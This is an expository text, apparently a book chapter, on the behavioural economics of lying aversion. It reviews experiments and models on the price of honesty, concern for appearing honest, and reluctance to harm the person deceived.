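The threshold rule says that a person lies once the gain exceeds their lying cost. Researchers can use it to estimate the price people put on honesty, but some economists also think it explains why people tell the truth. In their view, people dislike lying itself, and would rather get five dollars honestly than by lying, even when nobody is watching and nobody loses by it. This dislike varies in strength from person to person, and each person weighs it against the money.

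The view is appealing partly because it changes standard economic theory very little. People still compare costs with benefits, and lying adds one more cost. That addition explains why people forgo money in private games, why two people offered the same dollar behave differently, and why someone might refuse to lie for one dollar but agree for fifty. The view also doesn't depend on why people dislike lying. Kajackaite and Gneezy allow that the dislike could be direct or could arise indirectly, for example from a wish to keep a good opinion of oneself.

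### From ten prices to a curve

Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, write the view down as a utility function, which assigns a number to how much a person values each option. Let $m$ be the payment for lying and $e$ the money lost by telling the truth. Let $b$ be the value a person puts on each unit of money, and $C_i$ the cost of lying for person $i$. Then

$$V_i = \begin{cases} b(m - e) & \text{if the person tells the truth} \\ bm - C_i & \text{if the person lies} \end{cases}$$

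The person tells the truth when $C_i$ is greater than $b \times e$, so their price of honesty is $C_i / b$. Gibson and colleagues assume that $b$ is the same for everyone. If it isn't, a price partly reflects how much a person needs the money, so a rich student and a poor one could dislike lying equally and still have different prices.

Suppose ten people can each lie for various sums of money. Nine of them have prices of $0, $0.30, $0.70, $0.90, $1.50, $3, $4.50, $8, and $30, and the tenth would not lie for any sum.

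| Gain from lying | $0.50 | $1 | $2 | $5 | $10 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who lie, out of ten | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The person whose price is $3 tells the truth for 50 cents, $1 and $2, and lies for any larger amount. Each person switches at most once, but the share of the group that lies rises steadily as the offer increases. With ten thousand people instead of ten, the steps would be too small to see and the graph would look like a smooth curve. The more people whose prices are close to a given amount, the steeper the curve is there.

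Between $1 and $5, lying in this group rises from 40% to 70% because three people change their behaviour. Such a curve doesn't show that everyone becomes gradually more willing to lie.

When Gibson and colleagues designed their experiment, the main alternative was a model with only two types of people, those who never lie and those who always lie when it pays. Under that model, the curve would be flat. Hurkens and Kartik had shown in 2009 that the results of Gneezy's original deception game were consistent with it. An employer facing two fixed types can only try to hire the honest ones, but if people's prices vary, the size of the bonus affects how many employees lie.

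### Students playing chief executives

Gibson and colleagues recruited 261 students at the University of Zurich, half of them studying economics or finance, for an online experiment. Each student played a chief executive announcing the company's quarterly earnings. The true figure was 31 cents per share, and the market expected 35. The students read that announcing 35 was within legal accounting limits and that the decision was theirs alone. A computer played the market and accepted whatever they announced, so lying could not harm any other participant.

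Students always earned 1.50 francs for announcing 35 (a franc was worth about 87 US cents). The payment for announcing 31 varied from 0.30 to 1.50 francs, and each student chose at all five levels. The false statement was therefore the same every time, and only the amount a student lost by being honest changed.

| Money lost by telling the truth (francs) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
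| Share who lied | 18.0% | 47.9% | 68.6% | 77.0% | 78.9% |

Lying rose from 18% to 79%. A statistical test rejected the two-type model, in which each person either always lies or never does, whatever the share of each type.

The 18% who lied for no money are a puzzle, since a person who dislikes lying should tell the truth when it costs them no money. Gibson and colleagues suggest that some people have a negative lying cost, meaning they prefer to lie. Simpler explanations are possible. People with no lying cost had no reason to prefer either answer, so some would have picked 35. Others may have thought that a good chief executive meets the market's expectations.

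If many of the students were indifferent in this way, part of the jump from 18% to 48% came from people who had no lying cost and now had a reason to lie. That would fit the two-type model, but the model can't explain why lying rose another 31 points between 0.30 and 1.20 francs. When Gibson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the choices in which honesty cost nothing, larger sums still made lying more likely.

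These results are harder to compare with those of die-roll games. Kajackaite and Gneezy point to three differences: the business framing, the repeated choices and the statement that the false report was legal. As in the deception game, the instructions listed the false report as an option, but here they also gave it official approval. The students still saw it as dishonest. On a scale from −2 (dishonest) to +2 (honest), they rated the 35-cent announcement −1.17 on average and the 31-cent announcement 1.61. Even so, the official approval may well have made them willing to lie for less money.

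The repeated choices could also have exaggerated the effect of money. Someone who sees the same question five times with only the payment changed may conclude that the payment is supposed to matter. Die-roll experiments usually avoid this by offering different sums to different people, and they mostly find that larger sums don't increase lying. The chief-executive experiment is good evidence that many people have a finite price for a lie that the rules allow. It is much weaker evidence about the price of a lie that nobody has approved, and it didn't test large sums, since no student could lose more than 1.20 francs by telling the truth.

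### How the costs are spread

If everyone who lied for one sum would also have lied for any larger sum, the table shows how the students' prices were distributed. About 30% had prices between zero and 0.30 francs, 21% between 0.30 and 0.60, 8% between 0.60 and 0.90, and 2% between 0.90 and 1.20. Another 21% didn't lie even for 1.20 francs.

So the Zurich students' prices were bunched near the bottom and clearly not spread evenly over the range the experiment covered. Theorists often assume a more convenient shape. Parra (2022), in *The impact of lying aversion and prosociality on cheating*, models lying costs as spread evenly between zero and some maximum, so the share of people who lie rises in a straight line as the payment increases. If the highest price were $5, 20% would lie for $1 and 40% for $2. Parra uses this as a simplifying assumption, not an estimate, and his costs include the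 wish to look honest.

Gibson and colleagues also examined why the personal cost of lying is higher for some people than for others. The best predictor was how far a student treated truthfulness as a protected value, meaning one that its holder says must not be traded for any amount of money or other gain. They measured this with nine questions, such as whether truthfulness should never be sacrificed, whatever the benefits. Scores ran from 0 to 6 and averaged 3.82. For each extra point, students were about 17 percentage points more likely to tell the truth. Once the analysis included this score, differences between men and women and between fields of study were no longer significant.

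High scorers also responded less to the amount of money. In a supplementary appendix, Gibson and colleagues describe this as a discount on dishonest earnings, in which a franc gained by lying is worth less than one earned honestly. If a student with an average score applies no discount, a student at the 75th percentile discounts dishonest money by about 21%.

The appendix gives the moral cost of lying in units of utility, which can be converted to francs by dividing by the value of a franc gained by lying. The result is the loss from telling the truth at which, according to the model, a student is as likely to lie as to tell the truth. It is about 0.22 francs for a student at the 25th percentile of the protected-value scale, 0.40 for an average student, 0.64 for one at the 75th percentile and 1.90 for one with the maximum score.

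That last figure is an extrapolation beyond the largest sum in the experiment, and the model would give a finite number even if some of the top scorers would never have lied. The evidence that high scorers discount dishonest money is also weaker than the evidence for the overall rise in lying. A referee showed with simulated data that if one person in ten chooses by mistake, the same pattern can appear even when nobody discounts dishonest money.

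A more direct approach is to measure the personal cost of lying for each individual. Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig developed a paid test that separates a person's motivation to be honest from their desire to seem honest. They find systematic differences between people, and their measure predicts behaviour in other situations where people can lie.

### Broken promises and inflated claims

The idea that lying has a personal cost entered economic theory partly through work on promises. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson paired students at the Stockholm School of Economics, one as seller and one as buyer. The seller could invest 60 kronor, a little over $7, to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to split the 100, and if the seller rejected the proposal, both got nothing. A selfish buyer would offer almost nothing, so a selfish seller would never invest.

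In one version the buyer could first send a written message. Sixteen of 30 sellers invested, ten of them after the buyer explicitly promised them 70 or 80 kronor. All ten buyers kept their promises, although nothing forced them to. In another version the seller sent the message, and nine sellers threatened to reject any offer below a certain amount. Five buyers offered less, and only one of those sellers carried out the threat.

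To explain this, Ellingsen and Johannesson combined a dislike of unequal outcomes with a fixed "personal cost of being inconsistent". Suppose that breaking a promise feels as bad to a buyer as losing 10 kronor. A buyer who doesn't mind inequality will give up as much as 10 kronor to keep the promise. Now suppose the buyer also dislikes being richer than the seller, and each krona of difference feels as bad as losing a quarter of a krona. Handing the seller one krona narrows the gap by two, which is worth half a krona to the buyer. The buyer's net loss is then only half a krona for each krona handed over, so the same personal cost is enough to make the buyer hand over as much as 20 extra kronor.

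Fairness has the opposite effect on a seller. Accepting a somewhat low offer brings in money and also avoids the very unequal result of losing the whole investment while the buyer loses nothing. A seller who dislikes ending up worse off than the buyer therefore finds it harder to carry out a threat to reject such an offer, even if going back on the threat is unpleasant.

Ten kept promises is a small sample. If a quarter of the buyers had been ready to break theirs, all ten promises would still have been kept about one time in eighteen. The seller would also have known about any broken promise, so the buyers may have cared about how they looked. People may also keep promises because they don't want to disappoint someone who expects the money. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested this explanation and found that changes in what people expect can't account for the effect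 of promises. He concludes that people care about keeping promises for its own sake.

The theory most often cited for lying costs came from work on a different problem, how an informed person communicates with someone whose interests differ. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied a sender who wants to seem better than they are and incurs a cost for misstating the truth. The cost grows at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth.

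Kartik found that almost everyone exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts each claim, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than they are. Senders therefore bear the cost of lying without systematically fooling anyone. Those near the top of the scale can't exaggerate as far, so they all make the highest possible claim. One of his examples is stock analysts who inflate their recommendations to investors. His costs include fines and the effort of falsifying accounts as well as a dislike of lying, and he defends the increasing rate partly by pointing to penalties.

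### Does a bigger lie cost more?

In Ellingsen and Johannesson's model the cost of lying is fixed, while in Kartik's it grows with the size of the lie. A die-roll game in which each number pays a different amount should help to decide between them. Some players lie to get a higher payoff but don't claim the highest one. A fixed cost can't explain these partial lies, so the cost seems to grow with the lie.

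Suppose a lie costs 0.30 francs multiplied by the square of the overstatement in francs. Someone whose roll is worth one franc would be 0.70 francs better off by overstating it by one franc, 0.80 better off by overstating it by two, and 0.30 better off by overstating it by three. Overstating it by four would leave them 0.80 worse off. Their best choice is to overstate by two and claim three francs, which is a partial lie.

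This simple version still doesn't reproduce the surplus of fours in the Zurich die game. Everyone with this cost would overstate by two francs if they could, so only people who had rolled a 2, a sixth of the group, would claim four francs. All the surplus would be at five, the highest possible claim. A higher or lower cost would change the size of the overstatement but never raise the share of fours above one-sixth, and in Zurich it was 27%. To produce more fours, the cost would have to depend on something besides distance from the truth, such as a special reluctance to claim the maximum.

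Barcelo and Capraro (2019), in *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions*, report evidence that points towards a fixed cost of lying. They gave 347 American online workers a position in a list of 26 payoffs and paid each worker the amount at whatever position they reported. Some had position 19, worth 16 cents. They could have reported position 18 for 63 cents or position 20 for 50 cents, while the best payoff was 85 cents at position 25. Across this group and another with a better-paying position, 118 people lied, and only 10 of them chose a position next to their true one. Most of the others chose the best payoff or a good one near the start of the list.

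If small lies felt much less bad than large ones, more people should have lied by just one place. But position 18 may not feel closer to the truth than position 25 when the positions are only labels. The size of a lie could mean its distance from the truth or the money it brings in, and these need not have the same effect. For now, a fixed personal cost is a reasonable simplification when only one lie is available, but neither a fixed cost nor one that grows with the size of the lie explains the full range of reports in a die-roll game.

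### The odds of winning honestly

If people face a pure lying cost, their chance of winning should also not affect whether they lie after losing. Losers compare the money with the cost of lying, and neither depends on how likely they were to win. Imagine a large population with the same mix of prices as the ten people above, playing for a dollar. If they flip a coin, half of them lose, and 40% of the losers lie. If they roll a die and only a 6 wins, five-sixths of them lose, but 40% of the losers should still lie. The share claiming to have won would fall from 70% to 50% only because there were fewer honest winners.

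In experiments that vary the odds of winning, the share of losers who lie changes too. A loser's claim to have won is equally false whether the chance of winning was one in two or one in six, so a lying cost that varied with the odds would not come from a dislike of lying alone. The odds do affect how suspicious a claimed win looks to other people, and Abeler and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

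## The view that people pay to look honest

A claimed win looks more suspicious when wins are rare, and someone who cares how the claim looks may pass up money they would otherwise have lied to get. On this view, people forgo the money partly to look honest, whether to the experimenter, to an imagined observer, or to themselves. This concern can arise even when a lie leaves no evidence, because an observer who can't prove a lie can still think one likely.

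If this view is right, a person who refuses to lie for five dollars may value avoiding the lie itself at only three dollars, and value avoiding the suspicion that a high claim attracts at the rest. The same person might lie for four dollars if the claim looked innocent.

### Why liars stop short of the maximum

An observer who knew the results of the Zurich die game would have good reason to doubt claims of four or five francs, but no reason to doubt a claim of zero. About 35% of participants claimed five francs, though only 16.7% should have rolled the number that paid it. If everyone who rolled that number reported it, 52% of the people claiming five francs were lying. The same calculation gives 39% for four francs.

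A liar who claims four francs instead of five therefore gives up one franc and looks 13 percentage points less likely to have lied. Anyone who values that improvement at more than a franc will claim four. This gives liars a reason to avoid the maximum in particular, which the lying-cost models lacked.

Claiming four francs instead of five disguises a lie only while most liars don't do it. If they all claimed four, that claim would look suspicious and a claim of five would look honest. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of reports in which nobody would rather have made a different claim and the audience's suspicions match the true share of liars. In equilibrium, liars spread their claims over several high numbers, and more of them choose the better-paid ones.

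Real audiences may be less well informed, like the newcomers in Zurich, most of whom did not expect a surplus of fours.

### Changing the odds

Suspicion could explain the partial lies behind the surplus of fours, but there are other possible explanations. Abeler and colleagues put many of the explanations researchers had proposed into the same mathematical form and compared them with the pattern in the pooled reports. A model in which people care about looking honest but don't dislike lying itself did badly, because it often predicts that everybody gives the same report, which never happens. Eleven models could match the pattern, including one based only on a dislike of lying. The researchers devised four tests to distinguish between these models and ran new experiments with 1,610 students at Nottingham and Oxford.

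In one test, researchers varied the odds of winning. Students read that they would earn money for filling in a questionnaire, and that a chip drawn from an envelope would determine how much. Each student had a tray of 50 chips, each marked with its value in pounds, either 4 or 10. They put the chips in the envelope, shook it, drew one chip in private, put it back and wrote down the number. Some students had 5 tens among their chips, and others had 30. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about the same number of students in each group would draw a four.

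| | 10% chance of £10 | 60% chance of £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 146 | 328 |
| Expected to draw £4 | 131 | 131 |
| Reported £4 | 80 | 43 |
| Share of losers who lied | 39% | 67% |
| Share of £10 claims that were false | 78% | 31% |

The last two rows assume that nobody who drew a ten reported a four. Lying among the losers rose by almost 30 percentage points with good odds, although the lie gained them £6 in both groups. A £10 claim looked more believable with good odds because most of the people making it were telling the truth, whereas nearly four in five were lying with long odds. In an earlier version of the paper, Abeler and colleagues report the same effect in an experiment with ten possible outcomes.

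Dislike of lying can't by itself explain this result. Conformity, the idea that lying feels less bad when others lie too, predicts the opposite change. When more people win honestly, fewer have to lie, so each lie should feel worse and fewer losers should lie. The result also rules out four other models: a simple dislike of unequal payoffs, a reluctance to disappoint others, a wish not to look greedy, and the idea that people only maximise their money but make mistakes.

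Motives other than reputation could also explain the result. Students with a 60% chance of £10 may have come to expect it, so that reporting a four felt like a loss. Or they may have disliked ending up poorer than the many others who would get £10. Either motive, combined with an aversion to lying, also predicts more lying when the chance of £10 is high.

Roughly 28% of the losers in the table would lie for £6 when the claim was credible but not when it was suspicious. Their cost of lying, apart from any concern about looking dishonest, must therefore be below £6. Someone who applied the threshold rule to the long-odds experiment alone would have put it above £6.

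### Changing beliefs about other people

People might also lie more if they think others do. To test this, Abeler and colleagues tried to change students' beliefs without deceiving them. They asked 340 students to read about the game with a 10% chance of £10 and imagine two ways it might turn out. One group imagined that 20% or 30% of participants reported a ten, and the other imagined 70% or 80%. The students then guessed what had happened when the researchers ran the game a year earlier, and earned £3 if their guess was within three percentage points.

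The imagined figures affected the students' guesses, which averaged 41% in one group and 62% in the other. All the students then played the game. Of those who had imagined few high reports, 55% reported a ten, compared with 49% of those who had imagined many. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it goes against the idea that people copy what they expect others to do.

This counts against every model in which people match their behaviour or payoffs to those of others, and against models in which they are reluctant to disappoint others. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on the odds, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 15 points or more, and a rise of up to about 5 points is still consistent with the data. But conformity should have a large effect. With realistic values, a simple conformity model implied that 21% of the students would switch to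 a higher report.

Three other groups of researchers have tried to change beliefs by showing people how earlier participants behaved. Two found no effect. The third, Rauhut (2013), found that people who learned they had underestimated how much others lied went on to lie more themselves. But he compared them with people who had overestimated how much others lied, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

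### Letting the experimenter see the draw

If people pay to avoid suspicion, how much they lie should depend on whether the experimenter can find out the truth. Abeler and colleagues had 155 students draw a chip numbered 1 to 10 from an envelope and write down the number, then paid them that many pounds. Another 133 students drew their number on a computer that kept a record of it. These students sat wherever they liked, took their payment from an envelope of ten £1 coins on the desk, and left without meeting anyone. The experimenter later compared the remaining coins with the computer's record and could tell whether the person at each desk had lied, but not who that person was.

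Students claimed considerably less when the computer kept a record. Nine of the eleven models predict no difference, so this test alone rules out more models than the other three do. It again excludes the model with only a lying cost, and also the two that add expectations or inequality to a lying cost, which the change in odds had not ruled out.

The two groups also drew their numbers in different ways, which complicates the comparison. Someone with an envelope of chips can draw again until a good number comes up and feel that reporting it is hardly a lie, but nobody has that excuse when a computer draws once. It is also surprising that a record without a name attached would worry people so much. Perhaps some students didn't trust the anonymity, or disliked the thought of someone knowing that a lie had occurred, even without knowing whose. A further 69 students played with the record but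 without the anonymous payment. They lied even less, though the difference could easily be chance.

### Looking for people who lie downwards

None of the students with recorded draws lied downwards, although several models predict that some people will. A person who dislikes inequality may give up money to be closer to the rest of the group, and a person who fears looking greedy may do the same. Someone who merely makes mistakes should sometimes err downwards.

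A wish to look honest could still lead people to underreport when the draw is private. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, point to a die-roll study by Utikal and Fischbacher (2013) in which none of the 12 nuns reported either of the two best-paid numbers. Twelve honest people would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Some of the nuns probably rolled one of those numbers and reported a lower-paid one, perhaps because the true number would have looked like a lie.

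The table below combines the four tests. Its ten rows cover eleven models because the conformity row includes two versions of that idea.

| Explanation | Odds | Beliefs | Recorded draw | Downward lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying cost alone | fails | fits | fails | fits |
| Conformity | fails | fails | fails | fits |
| Dislike of unequal payoffs | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Dislike of unequal payoffs, plus a lying cost | fits | fails | fails | fits |
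| Reluctance to disappoint others | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Wish not to look greedy | fails | fits | fails | fails |
| Maximising money, with mistakes | fails | fits | fails | fails |
| Comparing the payoff with expectations, plus a lying cost | fits | fits | fails | fits |
| Wish not to look like a liar, plus a lying cost | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Wish to look like someone who hates lying, plus a lying cost | fits | fits | fits | fits |

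"Fits" includes cases where a model is flexible enough to allow any result. Both surviving models pass the belief test in this way, so passing it is weak evidence for them. The stronger evidence comes from the tests involving the odds and the recorded draw. The two models are also similar, differing in whether people care about the chance that an audience thinks they lied this time or about what the report suggests about their character.

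### A formula for both motives

To show that the two motives together can reproduce real results, Abeler and colleagues put numbers into a simple version of the model. A person whose true outcome is $\omega$ and who reports $r$ gets

$$U = r - c \cdot I(r \neq \omega) - \theta \cdot \Lambda(r)$$

Here $r$ is also the payment, and $I(r \neq \omega)$ equals 1 if the report is false and 0 if it is true. The lying cost $c$ is the same for everyone and for lies of every size. $\Lambda(r)$ is the share of people reporting $r$ who are lying, and $\theta$ is how much the person minds looking like a liar. The last term also applies to honest people, because an observer can't tell an honest high report from a false one.

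The researchers applied this to a die that pays 1 to 6, with $c = 3$ and $\theta$ spread evenly across the population from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, nobody lies to claim 4 or less, about 15% of the people claiming 5 are lying, and about 37% of those claiming 6 are. The table shows what three people who each rolled a 1 would get from telling the truth or lying.

| Concern for looking honest ($\theta$) | Report 1 (true) | Claim 5 | Claim 6 |
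|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.26 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.70 |

All three people dislike lying itself equally, but the one who cares little about appearances claims the maximum, the middle one tells a partial lie, and the one who cares most tells the truth. These numbers imply that about 38% of people who roll a 1 claim a 6, 18% claim a 5 and 44% are honest. People who roll a 2 lie less often, and those who roll a 3 or more don't lie at all. The model predicts that 7% of all people report a 1, 13% a 2, 17% a 3, 17% a 4, 20% a 5 and 27% a 6, which is close to the pooled data.

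If the calibration is right, falsely claiming a 6 costs the average person 3 units for lying and about 2.2 for being suspected of it, so roughly two-fifths of the cost comes from wanting to look honest. The units are steps on the payment scale, not dollars, because the pooled experiments paid very different amounts per step.

The model predicts the effect of the odds less accurately. It predicts that 60% of losers will lie when the chance of winning is 60%, but 67% did in the experiment. When the chance is 10%, the model has two possible equilibria. In one, 24% of losers lie, compared with 39% in the experiment. In the other, some winners are so afraid of looking dishonest that they report a loss. Both equilibria predict a large effect of the odds but understate how many people make a suspicious claim.

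Abeler and colleagues don't claim to have found the best formula. In an earlier version of the paper, they used a lying cost that grew in proportion to the money gained, and that formula also matched the main patterns. So the data support a combination of the two motives much more firmly than they support any particular figure for either.

### Three other models of reputation

Three other teams developed similar ideas at about the same time. Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, use almost the same formula but reverse what varies between people, so that everyone cares equally about looking honest but the fixed cost of lying differs from person to person. In equilibrium, a liar does equally well with any of the higher reports, because the added suspicion exactly offsets each extra franc. A person's lying cost therefore determines whether they lie, but not which of the high numbers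 they claim.

In the model, both motives reduce the number of liars, but they have different effects on what the remaining liars report. If people dislike lying more, the remaining liars report numbers closer to the maximum, because high reports attract less suspicion. If people care more about looking honest, the remaining liars spread over a wider range of numbers, and if they care enough, they use every number except the lowest. Khalmetski and Sliwka note that this can harm whoever relies on the reports, because although few are lies, any report above the minimum could be false.

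Fitting the model to the Zurich die game required choosing just two numbers. One was the weight on looking honest, estimated as a cost of 3.65 francs for someone who is certain to look like a liar. The other was how widely lying costs vary between people. With these values, the model predicts that about 36% of people claim five francs and 23% claim four, compared with 35% and 27% in the experiment. The fit is much worse without a concern for appearances, because all liars then claim the maximum. The model also fails without lying costs, because it then predicts that almost nobody reports a zero.

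In the fitted model, claiming five francs is worth only about three francs to a liar, because suspicion offsets the other two. A student who rolled the worthless six and reported it appears to have turned down five francs, but in the model a lying cost of just over three francs would have been enough to keep that student honest.

*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) also combines a dislike of lying with a wish to look honest, but lets the dislike depend on the size of the lie. It tests this model with experiments that resemble two of the four tests above. Most liars claimed the maximum. Partial lies were more common when the experimenter could not check the outcome, as expected if people tell them to look honest. They were also more common when the best outcome was less likely, because fewer people could then claim it honestly and the claim looked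 more suspicious.

Khalmetski and Sliwka fitted their own model to these experiments. When the experimenter could check the outcome, people behaved as if they cared less about suspicion and more about lying itself, even though being observed should make appearances matter more. The reason is that a lie the experimenter can check looks equally bad whatever number the person claims. Fear of discovery therefore adds the same deterrent to every lie, much as a stronger dislike of lying would, and leaves little reason to disguise the lie.

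Martin Dufwenberg senior and junior go further and leave the dislike of lying out of their model. In it, people care only about how much money an audience thinks they have gained by cheating. A false claim of five francs therefore bothers them more if the audience thinks they probably rolled a zero than if it thinks they probably rolled a four. Complete honesty can't be an equilibrium in this model, because if everyone were honest, the audience would believe every claim and anyone could take five francs without arousing suspicion.

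The model has many equilibria, including one in which everyone claims zero francs because any other claim would look like cheating. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg favour one in which nobody claims less than their roll earned, and people with low rolls sometimes tell the truth and sometimes choose a higher number at random. If each franc of suspected cheating feels as bad as losing three, its predictions are very close to the Zurich results ("eerily similar", in their words), with 37.5% of people claiming five francs and 26.8% claiming four. The model produces this match even though everyone in it is identical, so the Zurich data don't prove that some people are honest types and others are liars.

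The resemblance is weaker at the bottom of the scale. The same equilibrium predicts that only 1.8% of participants, about 7 out of 389, will report a zero, but 25 did. The model also fits poorly when draws are recorded. If the audience can see the roll, a person who minds each franc of cheating three times as much as losing a franc should never cheat, yet some students in the recorded experiments did. Letting people differ in how much they care would help with both problems, but would remove the model's main attraction.

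A harder problem for all of these models is that some people tell partial lies even when disguise is useless. In the recorded experiment of Abeler and colleagues, about 40% of the students who lied claimed less than £10, whereas the calibrated formula predicts that all of them would take the maximum. Khalmetski and Sliwka suggest that people in such experiments may doubt that anyone will check their report before they are paid. Another possibility is that some lies carry more stigma than others. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2023) combines this idea with a desire to look moral in a model that can also account for partial lies. Disguise is a good explanation for some partial lies, but probably not for all of them.

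### Looking honest to oneself

The Zurich researchers also ran their die game with sealed envelopes, so nobody could connect a claim with a person, and reports hardly changed. If people only wanted to impress the experimenter, far more of them should have taken the full five francs. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg acknowledge this problem and point out that the evidence on anonymity is mixed. Conrads and Lotz (2015), for example, had people flip a coin four times and report the results through channels that varied in anonymity. With more anonymity, more people claimed the maximum and fewer told partial lies.

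Another answer is that people want to look honest to themselves. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) proposed the best-known theory of this kind, self-concept maintenance. In this theory, people want both the money and to see themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without having to change that view of themselves. Because small amounts of cheating are easy to excuse, the theory predicts that many people will cheat a little and few will cheat as much as they can.

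The main evidence came from the matrix task, where people who could cheat claimed more than the control group but far less than the maximum. Paying $2 per grid instead of 50 cents did not increase the cheating. If people were weighing the money against a fixed dislike of lying, higher pay should have tempted more of them. If cheating is instead limited by how much a person can excuse, more money need not increase it, and may make a false claim harder to excuse.

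The theory also predicts that people will cheat less when they are reminded of moral standards. In the original experiment, participants first tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, the people who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer grids. Verschuere and colleagues organised the replication in 2018. Twenty-five laboratories followed the same plan, and the main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of them. Participants who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids. The 95% interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction close to the original size.

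The replication refuted the claim that this reminder makes people cheat much less. It did not test whether higher pay leaves cheating unchanged, and it gives no reason to doubt that people cheat less than they could. Self-image may still be important, because recalling a list may be a poor way to make people think about their own honesty.

Still, self-concept maintenance lost its most distinctive support. It predicts that people cheat only partially, and about as much whatever the pay, but so does Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, because the suspected cheating grows in proportion to the money. The matrix task is also poorly suited to telling the theories apart, because very high scores are implausible, which gives people a reason to hold back even if they don't care how they see themselves.

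Researchers disagree about how to model self-image. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg suggest that people avoid reports that would look like cheating if anyone were watching, even when nobody is. Their model would then apply unchanged to the sealed envelopes. Abeler and colleagues prefer to treat self-image as part of the lying cost. A person who has just rolled a die knows whether the report is true and is unlikely to forget within a few minutes, so a partial lie can protect their self-image only if small lies feel less serious than large ones.

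People know what they drew whether or not a computer records it, so if they cared only about their own opinion of themselves, recording the draws should have made no difference. It made a large difference, which suggests that many people also care what others would think. Self-image may matter more where the truth is less clear than with a die. Abeler and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people may find it easier to convince themselves that the profitable answer is also an honest one.

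## The view that people avoid harming the person deceived

In most reporting games, a lie costs nobody but the experimenter. Many everyday lies cost a particular person money, and someone who refuses to tell one may object only to taking ten dollars from a stranger, not to saying something false. If so, part of the apparent price of honesty reflects a reluctance to hurt someone.

The deception game mixes a reluctance to lie with a reluctance to harm the receiver, because the true message points her to the option that pays her more. In the control, the first player chose between the same payoffs without sending a message, which helps to separate the two motives.

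### The same money with and without a lie

Gneezy had 75 senders in each of the three deception treatments. The second row of the table comes from the control, a version of the dictator game.

| | Gain $1, other loses $1 | Gain $1, other loses $10 | Gain $10, other loses $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to get the money | 36% | 17% | 52% |
| Took the money when no lie was needed | 66% | 42% | 90% |
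| Difference (percentage points) | 30 | 25 | 38 |

The false sentence and the one-dollar gain are the same in the first two columns, but lying fell by half when the receiver stood to lose ten dollars instead of one. If people objected only to saying something false, the size of the receiver's loss would not have affected how often they lied. The bottom row is the evidence for lying aversion, because in every treatment many more people took the money when they could simply choose it than when they had to lie for it.

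In the middle column, 58% of people let the other player keep the extra ten dollars when no lie was involved. If the senders were similar people, about 58% of them would have sent the true message out of kindness, even if they had no objection to lying. In fact, 83% sent it, so kindness alone could explain about 70% of the truthful messages in this treatment. The same calculation gives 53% when each side had a dollar at stake and 21% when each had ten.

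The threshold rule needs one more term to cover both motives. Let $g$ be the sender's gain, $\ell$ the receiver's loss, and $a$ the weight the sender puts on each dollar the receiver loses. With a lying cost of $C$, the sender takes the money in the dictator game if $g > a\ell$, but lies for it only if

$$g > C + a\ell$$

Suppose a sender has a lying cost of $2 and would give up 30 cents to spare the receiver each dollar of loss. Her price of honesty is $2.30 when the lie costs the receiver one dollar and $5 when it costs ten, though her dislike of lying is the same in both cases. She would take one dollar from the receiver if she could do it without lying, but she would not lie to get it, although she would lie to get ten.

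### Does the lying cost vary at all?

Gneezy's results seem to show people weighing the gain from a lie against the harm it does. In *Would I lie to you?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2008) found that the same data fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome of lying.

The dictator game estimates how many people prefer that outcome. If a fixed share of them are willing to lie, dividing the first row of the table by the second should give roughly the same number each time. It gives 55%, 40% and 58%. A fixed share of 53% would predict lying rates of 35%, 22% and 48%, compared with the actual 36%, 17% and 52%. With 75 senders per treatment, chance alone could easily produce gaps this large. Hurkens and Kartik also ran similar new experiments. They again found an aversion to lying and again could not reject the simple account.

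If this view is right, nobody in Gneezy's experiment needs to have had an aversion to lying that enough money could overcome. Someone who lies to gain ten dollars but not to gain one, when the receiver loses ten either way, might have made the same choices with no lie involved, because one dollar seemed too little to justify taking ten from a stranger. The rise in lying from 17% to 52% would then show how people weigh their own gain against harm to others, and would not be evidence that honesty has a graded price.

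This is a failure to reject a hypothesis, which is weaker than evidence for it. The difference between the ratios of 40% and 58% is large enough to matter if it is real, but the samples were too small to tell. The simple account also assumes that considerate people are no more likely than selfish people to refuse to lie. Maggian and Villeval, in *Social preferences and lying aversion in children* (2015), found instead that children aged 7 to 14 who cared more about others were less prone to deceive, even when a lie would have helped someone else at no monetary cost. If adults are similar, the people willing to take a dollar when it costs the receiver ten should include an unusually large share of willing liars, but their ratio was the lowest of the three.

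The results of the chief-executive experiment in Zurich, where no participant lost money because of a lie, were inconsistent with a model with only two types of people. This gives some support to the idea that aversion to lying comes in degrees, but Gneezy's three treatments are no longer good evidence for it.

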